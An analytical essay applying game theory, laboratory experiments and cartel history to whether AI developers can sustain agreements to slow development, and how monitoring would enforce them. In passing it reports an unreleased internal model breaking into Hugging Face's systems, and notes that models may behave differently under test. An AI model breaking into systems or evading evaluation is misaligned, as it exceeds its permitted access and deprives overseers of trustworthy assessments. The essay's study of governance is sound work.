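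A firm that breaks an agreement gains only if it wins the race that follows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example with two states. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning alone is worth 1.5, losing or disaster is worth 0, and a race carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. A state then expects to gain by defecting only if it puts its chance of winning, assuming no disaster, above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. A developer with a close rival could hardly be that confident.

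In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Their answers fit both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, because firms in either game prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in whether a firm would still hold back once its rivals had stopped, as it would in a coordination game. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which suggests that he expects some firms to be tempted to defect.

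### A disaster at a known threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a disaster to the simple coalition model: every party suffers a loss if total effort falls short of a threshold. He found that a treaty can include everyone and hold without enforcement if the threshold is known and the loss is large.

In the coalition model with five developers, a unit of safety effort is worth 1 to each firm, and q units cost the firm that supplies them q²/2. Without a disaster, the best joint plan is 5 units each, and only three firms sign. Suppose instead that every firm loses X unless the total reaches 30 units, or 6 each. A firm that drops from 6 units to 1 saves 17.5 in costs and loses 5 in ordinary safety benefits, for a net gain of 12.5, but it also causes the disaster by bringing the total below 30. If X is more than 12.5, no firm wants to leave, and the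 agreement holds with all five.

A firm that leaves could do even worse than this. Suppose X is 20. The four remaining signatories can cut back to about 5.7 units each and leave the last 7.3 to the firm that left, which would rather do those units than suffer the disaster. That firm's payoff falls from 12 to 3.2. It also does more work outside the agreement than it did inside, which is the opposite of free-riding, as Barrett points out. This strategy requires the signatories to commit themselves first, which AI developers may not be able to do.

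If X is between 0.5 and 12.5, avoiding the disaster is still worth it for the group, but each firm would rather leave the work to others. So even knowing the threshold doesn't help if the disaster is mild.

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster makes no difference in Barrett's model, because the parties use its expected size. Uncertainty about the threshold usually ruins the agreement. Suppose X is 20 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 28 to 32 units. To be sure of avoiding disaster, the five firms must do 32 units, or 6.4 each. But a firm that does slightly less gains 5.4 per unit cut, after subtracting the ordinary safety it loses, and loses only 5 per unit from the added risk of disaster, so every firm cuts back. Once they are all down to 6 units, the risk is 50 percent. Each firm then gets 2 by staying there but would get 4.5 by dropping to 1, so they all drop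 and disaster becomes certain.

Uncertainty about the threshold made the firms want to reach 32 units together, up from the 30 that would have been enough before, but it also led each firm to do almost nothing. The firms would keep to 32 units only if each stood to lose at least 21.6 in the disaster. If the threshold could be anywhere from 25 to 35, that loss would have to be 60.

### Testing the theory in a laboratory

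In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these predictions on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 poker chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so no chip earned back its price for the buyer, but the group gained from each €0.10 chip. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost money, typically €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced individual pledges, neither of which was binding.

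| Threshold (chips) | Loss if the group falls short | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

For the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, a spinning wheel set the threshold after the students had bought their chips. Four of these groups bought enough to have some chance of avoiding the catastrophe, at most 20 percent, but all four fell short of the threshold.

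With a known threshold, 98 percent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, most students broke their pledges, and groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than half that many. The two failures with a known threshold each happened because one student bought far less than promised, so even a good agreement had no protection against a single defector.

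Talking also seems to matter. In a coordination game, players can use it to learn which equilibrium to expect. Barrett discusses an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which groups of six players faced a known threshold but could not communicate. Only half of the ten groups avoided disaster.

The model also predicts how much uncertainty an agreement can survive. A student who skips one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the €0.05 it would have returned. This raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. The agreement should therefore hold only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried five ranges, again with groups of ten:

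| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and may come from the same groups. The rows in between are new evidence, and they show cooperation collapsing close to the predicted point. The other six groups with a threshold range of 145 to 155 still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while every group with a range of 140 to 160 suffered it.

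According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face no threshold, but still not enough to prevent catastrophe.

### Which case is AI?

Nobody can say at what capability level developers would lose control of an AI model, or even what units to measure that level in. In this respect AI resembles the treatments in which the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips and every group failed. The statement that "superintelligence would be dangerous" gives firms about as little to coordinate on as that range gave those groups.

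AI is a more hopeful case because a group can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds when its members have more to lose. According to the model, a group in the experiment could have coped with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 if each member had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. A disaster that ended an AI company, or killed its staff, would be a very large loss compared with what the company would lose by delaying.

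The other difference is how danger accumulates. In Barrett's model, the parties' efforts add up, so one party out of ten can do slightly less and barely change the risk. With AI, the danger depends largely on the most capable model anyone has built. If four developers limit their pace and one races, the racer creates most of the danger, to itself as well as to everyone else, so it can't dismiss its own contribution as too small to matter.

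*Racing to Ruin* models a disaster that strikes when the leading firm's technology crosses an unknown threshold. Firms know only how the risk grows as they advance. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each stops if and only if its rival stops. Firms can therefore still cooperate without knowing the threshold, as long as they agree on the risk of taking the next step.

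### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises the highest safe level of capability at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than that level. While the leading firm is above the safe level, disaster strikes at hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits.

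A firm earns profit at the rate e<sup>αA − βB</sup>, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose they start level with each other and exactly at the safe level, and the hazard above that level is constant. If both pace, their capabilities grow at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and no disaster happens. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. By pacing together, they give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoid a hazard of λ. They are at least as well off pacing when

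λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This is the lower cutoff. Neither firm gains by speeding up alone, because its rival sees this at once and speeds up too. The firm that sped up first gets no lead and ends up with the payoff from both firms racing.

The upper cutoff is the value of λ above which a firm would slow down even if its rival never did. The rival's progress reduces the firm's payoff by β either way, so by slowing the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than the firms give up when they slow together. A leader who slows still avoids the hazard for a while. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, slowing is worthwhile, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot last.

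With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 3 (how fast the firms mark down future profits), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

| Hazard λ | Pacing forever | Racing forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Both race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium |
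| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and universal racing is not |

At a hazard of 0.4, this rules out pacing forever but not every mixture of the two. Ruling out every mixture requires heavier discounting than in this example.

The middle row, where the hazard is intermediate, is the coordination game. Each firm paces or races depending on what it expects the other to do, so public statements can matter. Even the vague endorsements of Amodei's September essay could help move firms from one equilibrium to the other.

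A leader may also lose little by slowing down to see whether its rival does too. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, just below the upper cutoff, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 percent of its value. The loss would be larger at a lower hazard.

The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so the cutoffs are easier to understand as annual rates. If firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 makes one unit 30 years, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. They are low because profits in the example grow by only about 3 percent a year when both firms race. The lower cutoff equals the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If pacing reduced their profit growth by 20 percentage points a year, it could last only if racing carried a hazard of about 20 percent a year. That condition is hard to meet in an industry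 where profits might double in a year.

A pause does less for firms that have already passed the safe level, because their existing models remain dangerous until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 0.75, waiting is worthwhile only if that takes less than about 0.085 units of time, or two and a half years on the same scale. If it would take longer, both firms race. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to make early.

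### What favours pacing

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.4, which was previously too low. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability, if the hazard rises steadily as firms move further beyond the safe level.

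A higher hazard, meaning a higher chance of disaster for a firm that has overshot the safe level, also favours pacing. Research that only lowers this hazard therefore makes racing more attractive, and a developer that does such research well could weaken the agreement that protects it. An agreement becomes easier to keep when research raises the safe level faster.

A patient firm has more reason to pace if the hazard grows during a race, because it gives more weight to the dangerous later years. Patience does not change the cutoffs if the hazard is constant.

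Fudenberg and Koh also examine the grim trigger, a threat to race forever once any firm defects. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability they would reach. The firms don't have to meet a separate minimum for patience, like the 0.5 in the two-firm table, because a firm that cheats never gets a period of racing alone. Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is not a credible threat, but the firms don't need that threat.

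They don't strictly need it below the cutoff either. In the paper's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, and then both firms pace. This leaves the firms little punishment to renegotiate, but it requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader may prefer to keep racing when that lead is large or safety is far behind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a different conclusion about rivals that are nearly level. In its model of two states, a frontrunner with a large enough lead may pause while the laggard races, but when the two are nearly level, both race because each fears the other will move first. Fudenberg and Koh's level firms can pace because each responds to the other instantly. The leading AI developers are nearly level but cannot respond instantly, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

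### More rivals, and rivals who won't stop

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers study two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, they note that part of the argument extends to more. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn, down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop. But this works only if every firm watches every other and trusts the others to reason correctly.

Competition does more damage in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As the number of firms rises, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago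 Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

These firms share a catastrophe, as Fudenberg and Koh's do, but the danger doesn't stop them from racing. The main difference is that each firm here chooses once, and its rivals cannot respond later. A firm that slows down therefore gains only the reduction in its own contribution to the risk, which shrinks as the number of firms grows. Real developers fall between the two models because they respond to each other, but take months to do so.

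Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find one way a single firm can improve the outcome. If it convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run would then be worth more than its direct effect of a few days, but only if rivals believed that the company would keep to a slower pace. A single six-week delay probably doesn't convince them.

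A rival might also be reckless. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other will never stop. If trust, meaning the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust the firms may stop or race forever, and at high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. In their numerical example, a race leads to disaster after one period on average, and a firm takes two periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Trust then counts as low up to about 9 percent and as high from about 17 percent. These thresholds are small because disaster is so close that a firm has little to lose by stopping. A smaller hazard would require more trust.

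The models are probably too pessimistic because they assume that firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing is easier to sustain if firms also care about the harm a disaster does to everyone else. But fear of a disaster sustains an agreement only if the disaster would hurt the firms themselves. An AI system that helped someone commit fraud or break into a hospital's computers could do serious harm without threatening any rival's profits, so fear of that harm would not hold an agreement together.

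### When firms disagree about the danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard and where the safe level is, but real developers know neither. The estimates of the hazard collected in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* vary widely. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so wide a spread.

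The people who run the companies also differ on how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Altman has said only that the probability is "not zero", and Hassabis only that it is probably not negligible.

Suppose three firms think a five-year race carries a 75, 25 and 5 percent chance of disaster, respectively. Those beliefs correspond to hazards of about 28, 6 and 1 percent a year. By the lower cutoff, each firm would accept pacing that reduced its annual profit growth by up to the same number of percentage points. The first two firms would therefore accept an agreement that costs 5 points a year, but the third would race.

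The other two firms can't make up for the least worried firm's racing. By racing, any firm can secure the payoff it expects from doing so, whatever its rivals do, and once the least worried firm is in front, its model determines the level of danger. The most worried firm could stop altogether without making anyone much safer, so it may keep racing even if it sincerely believes that the race is likely to end in disaster.

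The more firms there are, the less likely they are to all judge the risk high enough to pace, even if none of them is biased. If each of five firms has an independent 90 percent chance of reaching that judgment, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. Bias would probably lower that chance further, since a firm that expects to win has an incentive to believe the danger is small.

Firms that estimate the risk differently will also disagree about what an agreement is worth. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule for all the labs cuts it by 69 percentage points, to 5.8 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance, the rule cuts it by 21 points, to 3.8 percent. The less worried firm will therefore hold out for weaker terms, and it is well placed to get them.

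Disagreement about the safe level causes a separate problem. A developer may believe it is developing at a safe pace while a rival, using a stricter test, concludes that the developer is racing and races too. A shared test, even an imperfect one, would help by giving the firms a known threshold when the real one is uncertain. The experiments suggest that this threshold has to be precise. Evidence about the hazard helps an agreement most when it would change the mind of the least worried firm at the frontier, since alarming firms that are already worried does little.

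## Which monitoring would sustain an agreement

Rivals can respond only to a breach they know about. In the two-firm table, a firm that races alone gets 5 until its rival notices, and the minimum discount factor of 0.5 assumed that this takes one period. Suppose it takes m periods. A firm that cheats then gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, while a firm that keeps the agreement gets 3 throughout. With a discount factor of δ, keeping it is at least as good when

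3 ≥ 5(1 − δ<sup>m</sup>) + δ<sup>m</sup>, or δ<sup>m</sup> ≥ 0.5.

A lag of two periods raises the minimum discount factor from 0.5 to 0.71, and a lag of four raises it to 0.84.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

The same condition gives the longest detection lag an agreement can survive. Suppose the firms again have an underlying discount factor of 0.9 a year and face some yearly chance that one of them gains a decisive lead.

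| Yearly chance of a decisive lead | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 21 months |
| 50% | 10 months |
| 75% | 6 months |
| 90% | 3 months |

These limits are probably too high, because they rest on the assumption that cheating doesn't improve a firm's own chance of a decisive lead. They also shrink as an agreement gets deeper and the gain from cheating grows. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 5, the limit in the middle row would fall from 10 months to 4.

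A monitor doesn't have to catch every breach. If it has a chance d of discovering one in each period and never raises a false alarm, pacing holds when δ(1 + d) ≥ 1. With a 50 percent yearly chance of a decisive lead, the monthly discount factor is about 0.94, so a 7 percent chance of discovery each month is enough. The average breach would then stay hidden for 14 months, whereas the firms could tolerate only 10 months if every breach took equally long to surface. The average can be longer because some breaches would surface almost at once, and early punishment hurts a cheating firm the most. Random checks can therefore take longer on average to find a breach than checks whose timing a firm can predict.

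### Models that rivals cannot see

An AI developer can hide a breach by keeping a new model inside the company. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their model of racing and pacing. Each firm deploys its models after a fixed lag L, and its rival sees only the deployed models. A firm that secretly switches from the pacing speed g to full speed builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but both firms now move at the same speed, so the lead never closes.

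Whether this is worth doing depends on the hazard, λ. Take the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and a constant hazard above the safe level. Pacing forever is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. Cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e<sup>−(1.5 + λ)L</sup>)/(1.5 + λ) + e<sup>−(1.5 + λ)L</sup>/(2 + λ).

The first term is the profit the firm makes while its rival still paces, and the second is its profit after the rival finds out. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

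L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard λ | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.75 and the longest tolerable lag, the cheating firm would earn about 14 percent more at every later date than if the two firms had started the race level. With a longer lag, the advantage would be large enough for the firm to risk disaster to get it.

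Monitoring makes a difference only in the middle of this range. Below the middle, the firms would rather race anyway. Above it, a firm would rather pace than race ahead in secret, however long its rival took to notice. In the middle, fast monitoring makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium however long detection takes.

The length of these lags in calendar time depends on how fast the industry moves. On the earlier scale, where one unit is 30 years, the limit at a hazard of 0.75 is 8 years. That scale assumes a slow-moving industry. If everything happened ten times as fast, the limit would be about 10 months.

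The model also assumes that an AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. In practice, developers use internal models to build better ones, so a hidden lead could grow faster than (1 − g)L, which would shorten the tolerable lag. Internal models can also be dangerous, as OpenAI learned when an unreleased one broke into Hugging Face's systems. That danger gives a firm some reason not to cheat, but probably not enough to outweigh the advantage of a compounding lead.

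### Proving that a firm has stopped

Monitoring can also show firms that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a random delay. Stopping first is risky because the firm's technology no longer advances, while its rival, unaware of the decision, continues and keeps raising the danger. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

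In their exponential example, this happens when the rate at which news arrives is below

rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a hazard of 1, the result is 1/15, so the firms can tolerate an average delay of 15 periods. They can tolerate such a long delay because a hazard of 1 means that a race ends in disaster after one period on average, so even a small chance of stopping it is worth a lot. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 periods. If the average delay exceeds the limit, endless racing is the worst equilibrium, but the firms may still stop racing in other equilibria.

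Even with fast monitoring, each firm would like to stop second, because it gains a little extra technology while its rival stands still. This advantage is small when monitoring is fast, so neither firm holds out for long. They overshoot the point where they would have stopped with perfect information by an amount roughly proportional to the monitoring delay.

Partial improvements in monitoring can even do harm when firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. With the same parameters and a hazard of 1, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they can't, because each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation and so prefers to wait. Below 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes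 worthwhile and the firms can cooperate again. The same reasoning applies to any agreement in which each developer can wait for proof that the others have slowed down.

A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a selfish reason to let monitors in, because if it slows down secretly, it takes on the full competitive disadvantage and gives nobody a reason to follow.

### False alarms

Most evidence of cheating is ambiguous. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing a cartel is mainly a problem of information. A member may lose customers because a rival secretly cut prices, or just by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which the die may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 can blame 20 losses on bad luck, but luck would almost never produce 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, even though the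 rate is the same. More observations help separate cheating from chance, but collecting them takes time, so a monitor often has to trade speed for accuracy.

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from overproduction or weak demand. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still happen when demand is low. The members know that demand is the cause, and they compete anyway because if they ignored low prices, every member would start to overproduce.

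The two-firm table shows how expensive this can be. Suppose a monitor catches a breach with probability d in each period, but also raises a false alarm with probability f when both firms are pacing. After any alarm, both race for T periods and then pace again. Neither firm cheats if

1 − δ ≤ δ(d − 2f)(1 − δ<sup>T</sup>).

False alarms make this condition harder to meet in two ways. They make punishment more likely for an honest firm, so honesty protects it less, and they reduce the value of the cooperation that a firm risks by cheating. The table below assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a monitor that catches 80 percent of breaches.

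| False alarms per period | Periods of racing after an alarm | Share of time spent racing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2, but never needed | 0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 44% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 8 | 71% | 1.6 |
| 40% | No length is enough | 100% | 1.0 |

With false alarms in 30 percent of periods, two firms that never cheat still spend most of their time racing. Lowering the false alarm rate helps twice as much as raising the detection rate by the same number of percentage points.

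AI developers have a stronger reason than cartels to investigate a suspected breach before they respond. Prices recover after a price war, but a year of racing might end in disaster, and nobody can unlearn what they discovered during it. The investigation has to be quick because it lengthens the detection lag.

Stigler also explained that if a cartel can't detect cheating well, it sets its price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members have little to gain by undercutting it. The equivalent for developers is a shallow agreement, and most of the agreements they have signed are shallow.

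### How real cartels watched their members

The Joint Executive Committee, a group of railways that carried freight from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, is the best-known example of a cartel that behaved roughly as Green and Porter describe. Its office collected weekly figures so that each railway could compare its traffic with the total. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) examined the cartel's prices from 1880 to 1886 and rejected ordinary changes in demand and cost as the explanation for them. The cartel had switched between cooperation and price wars, which fits the theory. But price wars alone can't show whether a member had cheated, because the theory predicts them whether or not anyone cheats.

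The Sugar Institute put more effort into making cheating visible. Fourteen American refiners, who produced nearly all the country's cane sugar, set it up in December 1927. They agreed on rules that made secret discounts hard to hide, but never on a price. The first rule was that members sell only at publicly announced prices. A refiner also had to report every sale of damaged sugar, because it could otherwise give a customer a secret discount by invoicing good sugar as damaged. According to *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999), a standard measure of the refiners' power to raise prices doubled within a year.

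The refiners also sent their production and delivery figures to the Institute's staff, who returned only the totals. A firm whose share of the total fell could suspect undercutting without learning any single rival's figures. Sales figures were more sensitive, and the refiners shared them only briefly. The largest firms were the least willing to share. The largest AI developers may well be just as reluctant, since they have the most to hide from rivals who want to catch up.

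Genesove and Mullin found almost no sign that members of the Sugar Institute sent in false figures, although the Institute never audited them. One likely reason is that others could check a refiner's figures against its purchases of raw sugar. A monitor could likewise check what a developer reports about its training runs against the developer's main inputs, which are chips and electricity.

The Institute's members met every week and argued about who had broken the rules. They usually let an isolated violation pass, matched a persistent one in kind, and retaliated harshly only against massive cheating. Most formal models of cartels leave out such meetings, but the meetings dealt with the false alarms that make automatic punishment so damaging.

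Other cartels hired outside auditors, such as the international accounting firm that audited members' sales reports for the citric acid cartel in the 1990s. Stigler doubted audits, since even inspecting a seller's books gives only limited assurance that it hasn't cut its prices. He thought buyers were the only fully reliable source of information about prices. AI developers' customers are much less useful as informants, because they see only the models a company chooses to sell them.

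### When knowing more makes a race worse

Better information about rivals doesn't always improve safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to risk-taking. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

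Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk. Public knowledge is dangerous when it reveals that the teams are close. In the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

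The result also depends on the best-placed team being certain to win. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck, so a small lead raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. AI may be an exception, since a developer whose models speed up its own research could turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive one.

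Neither model contains an agreement. Because the teams choose their safety levels only once, they cannot respond to what a rival does later, so information cannot deter a breach. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

The two lines of research are about different facts. To enforce an agreement, a developer needs to know whether its rivals are complying, whereas knowing how far ahead or behind they are tempts it to cut corners. A monitor can report whether a developer has complied without reporting how capable its models are. Reporting compliance is enough for the trigger strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden development, in which a firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing.

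A monitor can't completely separate compliance from capability, because confirming that a rival has stopped at an agreed limit reveals roughly how capable its models are. Publishing only totals, as the Sugar Institute did, doesn't hide each firm's figure when there are only two firms, because each can subtract its own. Even so, a monitor should normally give rivals a verdict on compliance and keep capability scores confidential. A verdict that a firm has broken the agreement should come with enough evidence to convince the others.

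### What a monitor could watch

A monitor could look at a developer's computing, its internal models, its safety procedures or its released products. The entries below are rough judgements, and the lags assume the monitor already has the access it needs.

| Object | Detection lag | Main source of error | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training compute | Days to weeks for a large run | Better algorithms get more from the same chips | Few, if the monitor reports only compliance |
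| Internal models | Days to weeks | Tests miss abilities, or models behave differently under test | Many |
| Safety procedures | Weeks to months | A procedure may exist only on paper | Some |
| Released models | Often months | They reveal little about what remains inside | Almost none |

Released models are the easiest to check, since any rival can buy access and test them. But a firm that wants to cheat can delay releasing a model, which creates the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The White House accord covers safety procedures, which help prevent accidents but don't show how fast a company is developing new systems.

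Computing is harder to hide. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and many people have to know about it. The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know, as in Stigler's arithmetic for secret discounts. If each customer who gets a discount has a 1 percent chance of letting a rival find out, a firm with 100 such customers has a 63 percent chance of exposure, and a firm with 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. A secret kept by a few people is much less likely to get out, so monitoring computing is better for catching a large hidden run than for catching a small team with a clever idea.

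For agreements between countries that distrust each other, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building into AI chips a security processor that could prove to outsiders what a chip has done. An international body would oversee the factories, register chips and data centres, and take apart a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in every thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 10,000 compromised chips, the chance would be over 99.99 percent. But smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised chip, which the sample would almost certainly miss. Hardware checks are therefore much better suited to monitoring a limit on training than a ban on stealing models.

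Two rival blocs could also put two processors in each device, one made by each side, and have the device lock itself if their outputs disagreed. According to the proposal, this might raise the cost of security from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the cost of the chip. A bigger difficulty is time, because developers already own enormous numbers of chips without such processors, and inspectors would have to track those separately. Developers that want an agreement soon will have to rely on cruder evidence, such as power use, cloud bills and computer logs read on site.

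### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could do this monitoring. In his September 2026 plan, Amodei called them the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

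Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that the company gave this kind of access in October to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

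These arrangements could greatly shorten the detection lag. If each of six evaluators independently had a 10 percent chance of noticing a hidden training run in a given month, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one noticed it, compared with the 7 percent needed in the two-firm example. But the evaluators' chances aren't really independent, because a company that hid a project from one of them would probably hide it from all six.

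The terms also weaken the evaluators as monitors of an agreement. The lag ends only when rivals find out, so a delay in publication lengthens it even if the evaluator spotted the breach on the first day. A breach could also fall outside the agreed scope, and a company would have a commercial reason to redact the speed of a training run. Companies that signed a pacing agreement could fix much of this in advance by letting evaluators immediately tell the other signatories whether a company was complying, and by giving up any right to redact or delay that message.

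Bank supervisors have a government's authority, but these evaluators work at a company's invitation, and the company could ask them to leave. That may matter less than it seems, because rivals would see the expulsion at once and an agreement could treat it as a breach.

Because METR is present at both companies, it can also apply the same standard to each, which reduces the risk that they sincerely disagree about who broke the agreement. But this means one organisation holds the secrets of two close rivals, so a single leak could show each of them where it stands relative to the other, which is the knowledge that Armstrong and colleagues warn about.

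### Measuring capability by perplexity

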